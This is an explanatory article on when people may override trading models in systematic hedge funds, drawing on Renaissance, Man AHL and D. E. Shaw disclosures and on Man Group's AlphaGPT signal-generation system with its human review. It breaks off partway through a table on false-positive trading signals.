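# Human override and discretion in systematic quant funds

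## What a fully systematic fund is and where people still decide

In a systematic fund, rules run by computer choose the trades, and people choose few or no positions day to day. In discretionary trading, the alternative, a person chooses the positions, perhaps with a lot of help from computers. Systematic funds trade shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The best known are hedge funds, which are private investment pools that can borrow money and bet on prices falling as well as rising. The finance industry calls the people who build systematic funds "quants".

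According to *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017), about 31% of hedge funds were systematic at the end of 2014, and they managed 26% of the industry's money. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, a large seller of systematic funds. They sorted funds by searching each one's description for words such as "algorithm", "computer" and "model", so the figures depend on how funds describe themselves. The word "quantitative" was a poor guide, because many managers use statistics but still pick the trades themselves. Among funds that trade on broad economic moves, it appeared only 1.7 times as often in the descriptions of systematic funds as in those of discretionary ones.

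"Fully systematic" describes only how a fund chooses its daily positions. People still pick the markets, write the rules and decide how much risk to take. Man-AHL Diversified I L.P.'s *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is one of the fuller public accounts of how decisions are divided between models and people. The partnership invests through a trading programme run by Man AHL, a systematic manager in London. It states that investment decisions are "entirely driven by mathematical models" and, without contradiction, that the manager has full discretion over which data those models use. Because the document is a legal disclosure, it is good evidence of how the firm describes its process but much weaker evidence of what anyone there did on a given day.

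### One trade from data to execution

A hypothetical fund has $100 million of its own capital. It follows trends, buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling. It trades gold, among other markets, using futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at an agreed price on a later date.

The trade starts with data. Each day the computer collects the latest prices for gold and every other market on the fund's list. People chose the markets on that list and decided which data to buy. Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. says that cost is one reason Man AHL leaves data out, and that cleaning the data is often manual work. The partnership also warns that when data are wrong or incomplete, the manager will often keep producing forecasts from what it has.

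The computer uses the prices to calculate a signal, a measured pattern that a model uses to forecast a price. Suppose the signal is gold's return over the past three months, divided by the size of a typical three-month move. If gold is up 8% and a typical move is 8%, the signal is 1. People chose to measure three months rather than two or six, and they had to believe that trends persist at all. Researchers usually test such choices with a backtest, a simulation of how a model would have traded on past data. Man AHL's models generate signals over periods from less than a day to several months, so one market can have a rising short-term trend and a falling long-term one at the same time.

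Next the computer combines the signals into a single forecast on a scale from −1 (the strongest possible bet on a fall) to +1 (the strongest possible bet on a rise). Suppose the gold forecast is +0.8. People chose each signal's weight, or the statistical procedure that sets the weights.

The forecast gives a direction and a strength, but no dollar amount. For that the fund needs a risk budget, which people set, and an estimate of gold's volatility, the typical size of its swings over a year. Suppose the budget allows gold, at full forecast strength, to swing the fund's value by 2% in a typical year, and that gold's volatility is 16%:

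position = capital × risk budget × forecast ÷ volatility
= $100 million × 0.02 × 0.8 ÷ 0.16
= $10 million

If each contract covers $500,000 of gold, the model's target is 20 contracts. A real fund then adjusts that number for its other holdings, since a large silver position would partly duplicate the gold bet. Man AHL takes account of correlations between markets, expected returns, trading costs and how easily each market absorbs a trade. Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. adds that the manager regularly reviews portfolios and adjusts them "when necessary", but doesn't specify whether people or code make the adjustments. US regulators and exchanges also cap speculative positions in most futures, and they count all of a manager's accounts together.

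The order is the difference between the target and the current holding. If the target is 20 contracts and the fund already has 16, the computer issues an order to buy four. Software sends the order to a broker, and would split a much larger one into pieces to avoid pushing up the price. People chose the brokers and wrote the execution rules, and they can also intervene. Man AHL, for example, has tools that let staff do so when a system malfunctions badly.

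It matters very little whether this particular trade makes money. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reports that Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, explained this using the wheat he had once grown on thousands of acres. Any one stalk might do badly while most did well, "so you're working on statistics". A manager who watches the gold position lose money for a week learns almost nothing about the rule behind it.

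### Override, risk cut and model change

An override is a human decision that makes live positions or orders differ from those the running model generates. A risk cut is an override that shrinks positions without changing which ones the fund holds. In a model change, researchers develop and test a lasting change to the rules, which the computer then applies.

The gold position, once the fund has bought its four contracts, shows the difference.

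| What people do | Contracts the model calls for | Contracts the fund holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Sell all the gold on a rumour (override) | 20 | 0 |
| Halve every position in the fund (risk cut) | 20 | 10 |
| Halve gold's risk budget after research (model change) | 10 | 10 |

The risk cut and the model change both leave the fund with ten contracts, so an outsider could not tell them apart from the fund's holdings. The next morning, after the risk cut, the model's target is still 20, so people have to keep the position below it and decide at some point to stop. The model change lowers the target itself to ten, so no second decision is needed. An override can also affect only an order. If a manager had cancelled the purchase of the last four contracts, the fund would have stayed at 16 against a target of 20.

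Some reductions involve no human decision on the day. If gold's volatility doubles to 32%, the sizing formula gives a position of $5 million, and the computer sells ten contracts automatically. Man AHL has a process like this, which adjusts its exposure in real time as each market's volatility changes. So a quant fund reported to have "cut risk" in a bad week may have done so without anyone overriding the system.

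Hurried edits to the model are harder to classify. Suppose a frightened manager halves gold's risk budget without doing any research. The edited model's target is now ten contracts and the fund holds ten, so there appears to be no override. But the edit skipped the research required for a model change, so it makes sense to compare the position with the rules as they stood before the edit. By that comparison, it is an override. If a firm compared positions only with the edited rules, it could make edits like this and still truthfully report that it never departs from its model.

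### Leverage, drawdown and the Sharpe ratio

Leverage is the size of a fund's positions relative to its own capital. If the invented fund holds $300 million of positions on its $100 million, its leverage is 3, and a 1% loss across all of them costs it 3% of its capital. Futures make leverage easy because a trader puts down only a deposit, called margin, rather than the full price. Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. gives the example of a 10% deposit, where a 10% fall in the contract's price loses the whole deposit and a larger fall costs more than the trader put in. The partnership reports "considerable leverage" in its own trading, with roughly 10% to 40% of assets committed as margin. Losses have to come out of the uncommitted assets.

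A fund with too little capital left over after margin can lose money on a correct forecast. Imagine a more aggressive fund with $10 million of capital and $80 million of positions, whose brokers require 10% margin. Its model forecasts a rise, and prices end up 4% higher, but only after falling by 8%.

- The fall costs the fund $6.4 million and leaves it with $3.6 million of capital.
- Its positions are now worth $73.6 million and need $7.36 million of margin, which it does not have.
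- With $3.6 million it can support only $36 million of positions, so it has to sell the other $37.6 million at the low.
- Prices recover to 4% above where they began. The smaller position earns back about $4.7 million, and the fund finishes with $8.3 million.

The fund lost 17% even though its forecast was right. It would have gained 4% without leverage, or 32% if it could have kept its positions. It sold because of the brokers' margin rule and the leverage people had chosen earlier, probably in calmer conditions, not because anyone at the fund had changed their mind about the market.

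Real cases can be worse, because the calculation assumes that the fund finds buyers at the current price. Teitelbaum reported that in the summer of 2007 some funds had to reduce their holdings just as demand was disappearing. Many US commodity exchanges limit how far a futures price may move in a day, and prices have sometimes hit that limit for several days in a row with very little trading. A fund can run short of cash even when its position is hedged. Brokers generally count gains and losses on futures towards margin every day, but not those on options, so a fund that holds one against the other may have to close both early, as Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. warns its investors.

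Drawdown is the fall in a fund's value from its last peak. A fund that grows from $100 to $120 and then drops to $90 is in a 25% drawdown, because it has lost $30 of the $120. An investor from the first day is down only 10%. The fund has to gain 33% to get back to its peak. The aggressive fund above was in a 64% drawdown at its low point.

The Sharpe ratio is a fund's average yearly return above cash, divided by the yearly volatility of its returns. A fund that earns 12% while cash pays 4%, with volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. Harvey and colleagues divide the average monthly return above cash by the standard deviation of those returns, then multiply by the square root of 12. An average of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 2% gives a monthly ratio of 0.25, or about 0.87 yearly. The multiplier is the square root of 12 because, if monthly returns are independent, a year's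 average return is 12 times the monthly one while its volatility is only about 3.5 times as large.

Doubling a fund's leverage doubles both its excess return and its volatility, so the Sharpe ratio, which divides the first by the second, doesn't change apart from the effect of borrowing costs. Drawdowns, however, get about twice as deep. The ratio is therefore a fair measure of how good the signals are but a poor guide to whether the fund can get through a bad month without cutting its positions. People decide separately how much leverage to put on a good signal.

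### Renaissance, Man AHL and D. E. Shaw

Renaissance Technologies, which Simons founded in 1982, runs two kinds of fund. Medallion trades quickly and automatically across many markets, almost entirely with the money of the firm's own staff. It closed to new outside money in 1993 and had returned nearly all its existing outside money by about 2005. From the end of 1989 through 2006 it made 38.5% a year after fees, which were generally 5% of assets and 36% of profits. The institutional funds are for clients. The first, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), opened in 2005 and holds shares for months or longer, while Medallion turns over its holdings dozens of times a year. InvestmentNews lists two more, RIDA and RIDGE, which trade shares worldwide.

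Renaissance Technologies describes its method as a "uniform data-driven approach applied across all funds" and volunteers little more. When Teitelbaum asked Simons how many strategies Medallion used, Simons answered, "A lot." Some of what outsiders know comes from the firm's lawsuit against two former researchers, in which a 2007 ruling briefly described three strategies the firm had explored. The word "discretionary" in official records can mislead. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC* lists about $92 billion of "discretionary" assets for the firm, based on a March 2025 regulatory form. On that form, the word means only that the manager may trade without asking the client first, whether a person or a computer picks the trades.

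Man AHL began in 1987 as a futures trading firm, and Man Group bought it in two steps, in 1989 and 1994. It became known for trend-following in futures and later added many other strategies. It now trades more than 700 markets, according to GSFM's *Man Systematic (formerly Man AHL)*. It took the new name in June 2026, when Man Group finished merging it with Numeric, its other quantitative business, which had concentrated on shares. The combined unit manages $156 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *AI and talent war big factors in Man Group's quant revamp*, and AI was one of the reasons for the merger. Its researchers now spend less time on routine coding and more on developing and testing ideas. Man Group also automates part of its research with agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, its finance chief told a conference, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026).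 People set the rules that the computer later follows during this research, so automation has begun to reach the part of the process where people decide.

D. E. Shaw, which opened in 1988 and had more than $115 billion in investment and committed capital on 1 September 2026, is not a purely systematic firm. D. E. Shaw group's *What We Do* places its strategies along a "continuum from systematic to discretionary", with hybrids in between. A person choosing a position there may therefore be doing the ordinary work of a discretionary strategy rather than overriding a model. A Risk Committee, which includes senior executives and the chief risk officer, also manages how much capital each strategy gets. Capital is the first term in a sizing formula like the one for gold, so if such a committee halved a systematic strategy's capital, the model's output would fall from 20 contracts to ten without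 anyone overriding it.

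## Deciding who may override the model and on what grounds

An override policy is a firm's rule about when people may overrule its model. A complete policy states who can order an override and on what grounds, whether the override may add to positions or only cut them, how long it lasts, and how control returns to the model. Firms publish very little of this, usually a sentence or two in a legal document or an interview.

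Suppose the hypothetical fund holds 20 gold contracts when a war breaks out on a Friday, and the chief risk officer wants to halve every position before the weekend. If the risk officer can act alone, the fund holds ten contracts on Monday. If the policy also requires the agreement of the head of research, who thinks the model will work without an override, the fund still holds 20.

Then somebody has to decide when to end the cut. If it expires on Wednesday unless renewed, those who want to keep it have to make their case again. Otherwise, those who want to buy back have to argue for lifting it, perhaps while prices are still volatile. The model keeps calculating its target during the cut. If that target has risen to 26 contracts by Wednesday, handing back control means buying 16, and the policy should cover whether to buy them at once or over several days.

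### The "rare circumstances" clause

Systematic managers have promised for decades to override their models only in exceptional cases. An early example is in a letter from the US futures regulator, the CFTC (1991), about a trading adviser with more than $1.1 billion in managed accounts. After the market closed, the adviser's computer produced all its orders for the next day, and the adviser let nobody change them "absent extraordinary circumstances", a phrase the letter doesn't define.

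Nine years later the CFTC (2000) described another short-term trading programme in almost identical words. The adviser that ran it, whose name the agency withheld, also had trend-following programmes, and told the agency that it did not override those "except in rare circumstances". According to a footnote, the adviser could depart from its system if it judged that the trades would be difficult to execute or would expose an account to unusual risk. In rare instances it might also override the system to reduce market exposure.

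That is more than most firms have published since, but it names no person, sets no time limit and gives no test for "unusual risk". Whether the exception applied depended on the adviser's own opinion, so a client who felt misled would have struggled to show that the adviser had broken its promise.

The adviser also kept "discretion over all computer-generated trading parameters", meaning settings such as how much past data a signal uses or how much risk to allocate to each market. That wording let the adviser make hurried edits to its model without counting them as overrides.

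Both letters repeat descriptions that the advisers gave the agency. Its staff relied on them when granting relief from unrelated rules. Neither letter sets a standard for overrides.

### What Renaissance, Man AHL and D. E. Shaw have committed to

Renaissance's rule is "no interference" with the model, one of five principles that its chief executive, Peter Brown, listed in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). He explained that success tempts people to think they understand markets, but the staff know how to build large mathematical models, "and that's all we know". The staff make an exception when something is going on in the world and they think the model underestimates the risk. Then "we'll cut back", Brown said, though he called such occasions "pretty rare".

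Brown did not explain who makes that decision, but his stories suggest part of the answer. In March 2000, as internet shares began to collapse, the head of risk control told him he was worried about the size of the firm's positions in them. Brown, who ran share trading with Robert Mercer, told him not to worry because the computer knew what it was doing. After three days of losses, Brown admitted to Simons that he had misjudged the risk and offered to resign. Simons replied that the experience had made Brown more valuable. The risk head could warn Brown in 2000 but apparently could not cut the positions himself. In August 2007, four executives, including the risk head, debated what to do, and Brown lost three to one.

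Brown's principle concerns world events whose risk the model underestimates, but Renaissance has also stepped in when its data was unreliable and the market disorderly. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US shares fell by 9% or 10% and recovered within about half an hour, the staff saw trades at absurd prices and long delays in the price feeds. The firm "sat out for a little while" and then resumed. Brown was talking from memory to a bank that serves quant funds, so the interview is better evidence of how Renaissance's leaders think about overrides than of how often they make them.

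Man AHL's public wording has become less absolute. In its report for 2013, Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. told investors that the manager "does not engage in discretionary trading during drawdowns or at other times". The matching passage in the fund's report for 2025 still says that mathematical models drive every decision but omits that promise. The change does not show that Man AHL trades differently, since the lawyers may simply have preferred to promise less. The 2025 report also says the manager relies on models and data "rather than granting trade-by-trade discretion" to its investment staff. This commitment is narrower, because a committee could halve every position in the fund once, in a crisis, without obviously breaking it.

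Man AHL's documents spell out only one ground for live intervention, which is a significant system malfunction. The *Second Addendum to the Prospectus* (2018) of Man AHL Diversified Futures, a Bermuda fund that uses the same trading programme, calls the means of intervening a "kill switch", while the 2025 report refers to "tools". Neither document identifies who may use them. Both warn that models can produce unexpected results in unforeseen or improbable conditions, and the 2025 report adds that such results may or may not count as malfunctions. The documents therefore don't state whether staff may stop a system that is running as its programmers intended in a market nobody foresaw.

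Man AHL describes who monitors the fund and who reviews malfunctions. In 2018 its chief risk officer reported to Man Group's finance chief and was independent of the people running the portfolio. The risk staff checked liquidity (how easily the fund could sell its holdings) and raised problems with the investment team, but could also escalate them to senior management. By 2025 an escalation committee of senior staff was overseeing the review of each malfunction after someone had found it. These arrangements cover monitoring and repair but do not specify who can order the fund to exit a position at short notice.

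D. E. Shaw's executives, who have described the most active approach, told the Financial Times (2019) that they frequently use common sense to overrule their algorithms. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the firm quickly reduced its exposure to the Moscow stock market. A year later, when Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light, it pared back its bets on the carmaker. The firm's web page *Investment Approach* explains that a quantitative forecast may not account for an unusual event that the firm's analysts know about.

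The two firms may be counting different things, which could explain why "frequently" sounds like the opposite of Brown's "pretty rare". Only about half of D. E. Shaw's $50 billion was in quantitative strategies in 2019, and the Financial Times does not specify which strategies held the Russian shares or the Volkswagen bets. If they were hybrid strategies, the cuts may not have been overrides. The article also does not give the size of the cuts or say whether they made or saved money. It reports that some of the firm's strategies are so fast or complex that they are almost beyond human understanding. People can hardly dispute the reasoning behind such a strategy's forecasts, so their grounds for stepping in have to come from outside the model, such as a news event or a failed data feed.

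| Firm and date of statement | Who decides | Stated grounds | Cut or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed adviser, 1991 | Not stated | "Extraordinary circumstances" | Not stated |
| Unnamed adviser, 2000 | The adviser, in its own opinion | Difficult execution or unusual risk | Mentions only cuts |
| Renaissance, 2023 | Not stated | World events whose risk the model underestimates | Mentions only cuts |
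| Man AHL, 2018 and 2025 | Not stated | Significant system malfunction | Not stated |
| D. E. Shaw, 2019 | Not stated | Shocks that algorithms handle badly | Both examples are cuts |

None of these firms has published a time limit for overrides or a procedure for giving control back to the model.

### Cutting, adding and handing back control

A rule that lets people cut positions but never add to them limits the damage they can do. If they are wrong, the fund misses some profit and pays some trading costs, but nobody can risk the firm by increasing positions on a hunch. The rule also prevents some arguments. In August 2007, for example, Brown thought Renaissance should, if anything, increase its positions, which he could not have proposed under such a rule.

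The difficulty is deciding what counts as a cut. Suppose a fund has bought $10 million of gold and has a $8 million bet on silver falling. Assume that each metal has a volatility of 16% and that their correlation, which measures how closely they move together, is 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. In a typical year the gold position swings by $1.6 million and the silver position by $1.28 million, but they partly cancel out:

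combined swing = √(1.6² + 1.28² − 2 × 0.8 × 1.6 × 1.28) = $0.96 million

If a nervous manager now closes the silver bet, the fund's total positions fall from $18 million to $10 million. But its typical yearly swing rises by two thirds, to $1.6 million, because the silver bet was offsetting some of the gold bet's swings. A promise to override only "to decrease market exposure", like the one in the 2000 letter, therefore means little until the firm says which measure of exposure has to fall. Halving every position avoids the problem because it halves both measures.

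A sensible time limit on an override depends on how long the model normally holds its trades. The adviser in the 2000 letter held its trend-following trades for eight to ten weeks on average and its short-term trades for two to five days. If the firm had set a single five-day limit for all its programmes, an override could have lasted about a tenth as long as a typical trend-following trade but longer than most short-term trades.

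How the model regains control depends on why people stepped in. When Renaissance sat out the flash crash, staff could check whether price feeds had caught up and trades were happening at believable prices. A political crisis has no comparable test for when it is over. After D. E. Shaw reduced its Russian exposure in 2014, the conflict in Ukraine went on for years, and the firm has not disclosed when or whether it let its algorithms rebuild the position. An expiry date is more useful for this kind of override, because someone has to argue for the cut again rather than leave it in place out of habit.

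### Discipline and responsibility

Many managers sell systematic funds on the promise that they take emotion out of investing, and overrides can bring it back. People feel the strongest urge to step in after large losses, when they are frightened and tired. Brown argues instead that even a perfectly calm person at Renaissance has no insight into markets to add. Overrides also affect how well investors can judge a fund by its past results. Those results are a useful guide if they came from tested rules that the computer will apply again. The more often people step in, the more the results depend on their judgement, which no backtest can reproduce.

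Harold de Boer, head of research and development at the Dutch trend-following firm Transtrend, makes the opposite case in *Does the captain still fly?* (2021). A questionnaire that investors use to vet managers asks what percentage of a trading approach is systematic and what percentage is discretionary. Transtrend had always answered "100 percent systematic", which was accurate because rules determine what it buys and sells, how much and when. But people at Transtrend choose the markets without a system, and they wrote the rules and have revised them for 30 years. De Boer proposed a new answer, "100 percent systematic as well as 100 percent discretionary".

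De Boer's main argument is an analogy between a trading system and an autopilot. If passengers ask why the plane is flying over Iceland, the pilot can't reply that the autopilot chose the route. A pilot who disagreed with the course should have changed it. De Boer writes that investigators often trace crashes to human error, and that the error is usually a failure to intervene. He concludes that "the system says so" can never excuse irresponsible behaviour, and that a firm which abolishes discretion relieves its staff of responsibility for what they could have prevented.

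De Boer considers a counterexample, the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. Some people he knows would rather pilots could not overrule the autopilot. He respects that view but trusts people more than machines, partly because people can be held responsible. He also mentions the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, where the pilots were unable to take over. Authority to override a fund's model is likewise useless if the person who has it cannot control the system.

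The claim that people usually err by doing nothing is weaker for funds than for planes. It comes from investigations of crashes, and a needless override seldom causes a disaster. It more often costs a fund something like half a percent, which nobody investigates. Pilots also get much clearer feedback than fund managers, who have no equivalent of an altimeter to show them that a trading rule has stopped working. De Boer offers no trading figures and no case in which Transtrend overrode its own system.

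De Boer's point about responsibility doesn't depend on how often either error happens, because someone at the firm chose to run the model today and could have chosen otherwise. Brown would probably agree, since he offered to resign over losses on positions that a computer had picked. They differ more over who must justify a decision. At Renaissance, the person who wants to interfere must explain why this is one of the rare occasions that call for it. In de Boer's view, the person who left the system alone may have to explain that choice too.

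De Boer writes that when the system's output doesn't "sound good", the staff have a responsibility to adapt it. If they do that through research and testing, they are changing the model, which Renaissance's researchers also do. The disagreement is therefore about what a person should do in the hours or days before the research is finished, and de Boer doesn't say how far they should go during that time.

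### Cogence, a separate fund for human judgement

Another way to use human judgement is to give human traders a separate fund. In September 2025, D. E. Shaw was raising $3 billion to $5 billion for the Cogence Fund, in which traders would make all the decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *DE Shaw Raising $5 Billion in First Hedge Fund Run by Humans* (2025). It was due to start trading on 1 October. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw to launch first human led hedge fund* reported that the traders would study companies and markets directly to find opportunities in shares and credit around the world. The firm already had more than half of its hedge fund capital in discretionary strategies, but Cogence was its first fund to rely on them entirely. By November 2026 the fund had raised about $6 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw assets hit $125bn as quant giant expands AI capabilities*.

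Cogence has no model to overrule, so the question of who may override it does not arise. The traders' results will also be separate from those of any model. In a fund that mixes models with human adjustments, outsiders cannot tell which of the two earned the money. Investors can choose whether to put money into human judgement.

D. E. Shaw also plans to separate some of its systematic trading, putting the share and futures strategies that can absorb the least money into an internal fund, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw extends redemption timelines, shutters funds*. Staff will provide about half the capital and the firm's flagship fund, Composite, the rest. The firm says the fund is meant to keep talented employees, so the plan is not evidence that its view of overrides has changed.

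A separate fund solves only part of the problem. If a Cogence trader learns something alarming about a carmaker, the trader can sell its shares there, but a systematic strategy elsewhere in the firm may still be buying them. Somebody then has to decide whether the trader's knowledge should affect the other portfolio, the same decision D. E. Shaw faced over Volkswagen in 2015. A client invested in both funds could also pay for two opposite bets. The adviser in the 2000 letter had to warn its clients about this, because its short-term programme could cancel out profitable positions in its trend-following programmes while clients paid commission on both.

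The Financial Times reported in 2019 that some rivals thought D. E. Shaw had moved too far from its origins. Two Sigma, a large quant firm founded by former D. E. Shaw executives, has avoided mixing systematic and discretionary investing.

### What investors are told

Man AHL's investors know that people can intervene, but the 2025 report of Man-AHL Diversified I L.P. warns that the manager does not expect to disclose the malfunctions it discovers. The manager may also choose not to fix them, and it generally does not assess whether they were large enough to matter. Investors bear the resulting losses unless the manager was negligent, acted in bad faith or breached its duties to them.

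If the manager causes a mistaken trade, the manager normally pays for any loss and the fund keeps any gain. The report has no rule for losses from deliberate overrides, which are neither malfunctions nor mistaken trades. Presumably investors bear those losses as they would any others.

Fund documents can be much more exact about exceptions when a regulator wants them to be. Man AHL Diversified Futures, which Hong Kong's securities regulator had authorised for sale there, could use no more than 35% of its value as initial margin "except in extraordinary circumstances". That phrase is as vague as the one in the 1991 letter, but it applied to a numerical limit, and the manager had to notify the regulator and the fund's custodian immediately if such circumstances arose. The prospectus includes no similar duty for the kill switch.

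None of the three firms has published a count of its overrides, so "rare" and "frequently" remain their own descriptions. An investor who wants to check could ask for the model's target positions alongside the positions the fund held. Some managers have long kept records of their models' output. The adviser in the 2000 letter filed the signals its programs generated and made them available for inspection. Comparing those signals with its trades would have revealed any override of an order, but not a hurried change to the parameters, because that would have changed the signals too.

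## Approving a model before it trades

A firm that wants to prevent hurried changes to its models has to review every change before it goes live. In this pre-trade review, people decide whether a new or altered model may trade, and with how much money. In a thorough review, they require a written hypothesis, check the data, backtest the model on data the researcher hasn't used, and estimate trading costs. The model then trades a small amount of the firm's own capital. If it later gets client money, the firm caps the amount.

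### Man AHL's machine-learning models

Machine learning algorithms find patterns in data without anyone specifying which patterns to look for. *The rise of machine learning* (Ledford, 2017), written by Man AHL's chief scientist, reports that the firm had researched these methods for about five years and had traded them in client programmes since early 2014. That implies roughly two years of research before the firm used them to trade client money.

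According to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016), clients' portfolios already contained machine-learning algorithms from the firm's Oxford research unit, while the firm was still trading only seed capital with deep learning, a newer method that uses neural networks with many layers. The magazine first described the seed capital as shareholders' money, then corrected this to capital earmarked for researching new algorithms. Man AHL said the algorithms in clients' portfolios had been successful.

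Man AHL hasn't published the pass marks for either stage, but Ledford gives an example with plenty for a reviewer to examine. In the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, volunteers vote on what they see in images. An algorithm learns how reliable each volunteer is and weights the votes accordingly. Researchers applied the same method to brokers' share recommendations, treating each broker as a volunteer of unknown reliability.

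The hypothesis is that some brokers give better advice than others and that their records show which ones do. A reviewer would want the hypothesis in writing before the backtest, because a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards.

The data need checking next. A database may date a broker's upgrade to Monday even though the vendor added it on Wednesday. A backtest that buys on Monday then profits from information the fund could not have had, an error called lookahead bias. The database may also omit brokers that have closed, and some may have closed because their advice was bad.

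For the backtest, the researcher might fit the model on data from 2000 to 2015 and keep 2016 to 2025 for a final test. This works properly only once, because if the model fails and the researcher adjusts it, those ten years are no longer unseen data for the next test, and after enough attempts some version will pass by luck.

Costs can turn a correct forecast into a losing trade. Suppose the broker signal earns 6% a year before costs and the fund replaces its positions 50 times a year. If buying and selling a position costs 0.06% when the fund trades $5 million, costs take 3% a year and leave 3%. Larger orders push prices further. A common approximation is that the cost per dollar traded rises with the square root of the order's size:

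yearly profit = size × (6% − 3% × √(size ÷ $5 million))

The fund makes $150,000 on a $5 million position and nothing on a $20 million one. Profit peaks at about $178,000 with a position just under $9 million, so a reviewer would cap the signal near that size however good its forecasts were.

A trial with $1 million of the firm's own capital would show whether the data arrive on time and the orders go out correctly. It would provide little evidence about costs at $9 million or about profit. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 does worse than cash in about a quarter of six-month periods, while a worthless one beats cash in about half of them, before costs.

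Firms can also limit how much of the investment process they change at once. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, said in LSEG's podcast interview *Centuries of Strategy* that his rule of thumb is to try to change about 10% of the process each year, whether results are good or bad, because "there's never a good time to make a change". Managers don't want to lock in losses when they are losing or spoil anything when they are winning.

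### The Renaissance simulator that made money

A model can pass its backtest and still fail because the program that trades it differs from the program that tested it. Peter Brown told Goldman Sachs that when he joined Renaissance in 1993, the firm's share-trading strategy made money in simulation but consistently lost it in live trading. About half a dozen very clever mathematicians worked there, but they had taught themselves to program and had no idea how to build large systems.

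Brown had an improvement to the simulator that his colleagues were going to code into the trading system. He asked how they would know that the two programs gave the same answers, and they told him that reading the code carefully would be enough. Brown thought this explained the losses, because nobody can verify a program's results just by reading it.

Reading a model's code can fail to reveal a problem. Suppose a company splits each of its shares into two, and the price drops from $100 to $50 although nobody has lost anything. The simulator uses historical prices that the data vendor has already adjusted for the split. The live system uses raw prices, so it registers a 50% fall and buys the stock because it looks cheap. A reviewer could read both programs line by line without finding a mistake, because each does what its author intended and the difference is in the data.

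Running both programs on the same day's live data and comparing their orders would expose the problem immediately. If the orders differ, the software or its inputs are at fault. If they match but the live system still loses money, the simulator may be assuming better prices or lower costs than the fund can get in practice, in which case rewriting the trading code won't help.

Brown didn't say which errors he found or what check replaced the reading. He and Robert Mercer rewrote the entire share-trading system and, in about 1996, took charge of trading shares. Mercer had told Brown that "the way to gain control of this company is to take over the code". After 2002 they set out to use the same code for currencies, bonds, options and futures, which meant persuading researchers to abandon programs they had spent a decade writing. Brown was recalling, thirty years later, a project that made his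 career, and the mathematicians might tell the story differently.

### AlphaGPT

Man Group has automated much of the work that comes before the review. Its system AlphaGPT proposes trading signals, writes the code for them and runs the backtests. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* reported in July 2025 that Man Numeric had begun using it. Man Numeric was separate from Man AHL at the time, so AlphaGPT's record is not evidence about the machine-learning models Ledford described.

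According to the newsletter AI Street, which summarised Man Group's own article, one part of the system generates hypotheses, another turns them into Python code that works with the firm's research software, and an evaluator checks each result for statistical significance, risk and economic sense. Bond told LSEG that the firm uses different language models for different steps, since some are better at code and others at forming hypotheses. Man Group's system can propose its own ideas, while the similarly named academic system described in *Alpha-GPT* (2023) starts from an idea that a human researcher supplies.

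Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, described the review of AlphaGPT's signals in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. Before the backtest, AlphaGPT has to state a hypothesis and an economic reason for it, and then stick to it. If the system predicts that a pattern makes shares rise and the test shows that they fall, it can't reverse the signal and count the result as a success. Human researchers follow the same rule. People review every step, developers inspect the code line by line, and the signal must meet thresholds set by the investment committee. Staff then compare the signal's live results with the research.

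Brown rejected line-by-line inspection as a check at Renaissance. Using it is less of a weakness at Man Numeric, which has other checks too, but inspection could still miss an error like the share split.

AlphaGPT also logs a reason for each choice, which Fang said gives more visibility than people often provide. The log is useful for finding out what the system did, but it is weaker evidence of why, because the reason a language model gives for a choice may not be what led to that choice.

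By July 2025 the investment committee had approved several dozen AlphaGPT signals for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. "I wouldn't call it autopilot," Fang said, citing the number of checkpoints. Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, likewise said in WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* that human committees vet the AI's ideas before they can be traded. In these articles the firm gives no figures for how many signals the committee rejected, how much money the approved ones trade or what they have earned.

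Fang listed lookahead bias among the problems his team met, and language models make it harder to avoid. Text from the 2010s contains information about which companies succeeded in those years. If a model trained on that text suggests a signal, a backtest on the 2010s doesn't test the signal on unseen data. The cleanest remedy is to test only on data from after the model's training ended, but for a recent model that may be less than a year of data.

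D. E. Shaw lets its trading desks build their own AI tools, while a central team enforces rules on which models they may use and logs what staff type into them, according to *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a 2026 commentary from the McCombs School of Business. These rules cover the tools, but how the firm approves a signal that came from one is not public.

### How many approved signals are real

AlphaGPT can produce a workable research idea in minutes rather than days. Bond told LSEG that even if AI never raises how many ideas each researcher has, a firm can have far more "digital researchers" and therefore far more ideas. More ideas also mean more false ones. Quants call it p-hacking to build strategies that succeed in backtests because of chance patterns that later fail to repeat. According to *Can history resolve factor investors' p-hacking questions?*, the economist Campbell Harvey, who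 co-wrote *Man vs. Machine*, showed in 2017 that many published investment strategies were statistically dubious.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate signals, of which 20 can forecast prices and 980 are worthless. Their test has a 5% significance level, so a worthless signal has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and 80% power, so a real signal has an 80% chance of passing.

- Worthless signals that pass: 980 × 0.05 = 49
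- Real signals that pass: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Share of passing signals that are real: 16 ÷ (49 + 16) = 25%

The reviewer receives 65 signals with good backtests, and about three quarters of them are worthless. The 5% in a "5% test" is the share of worthless candidates that pass, not the share of passing signals that are worthless, and there were 49 worthless candidates for every real one.

The result depends heavily on how researchers run the search. The shares below come from unrounded counts.

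| Search | Worthless signals that pass | Real signals that pass | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 49 | 16 | 25% |
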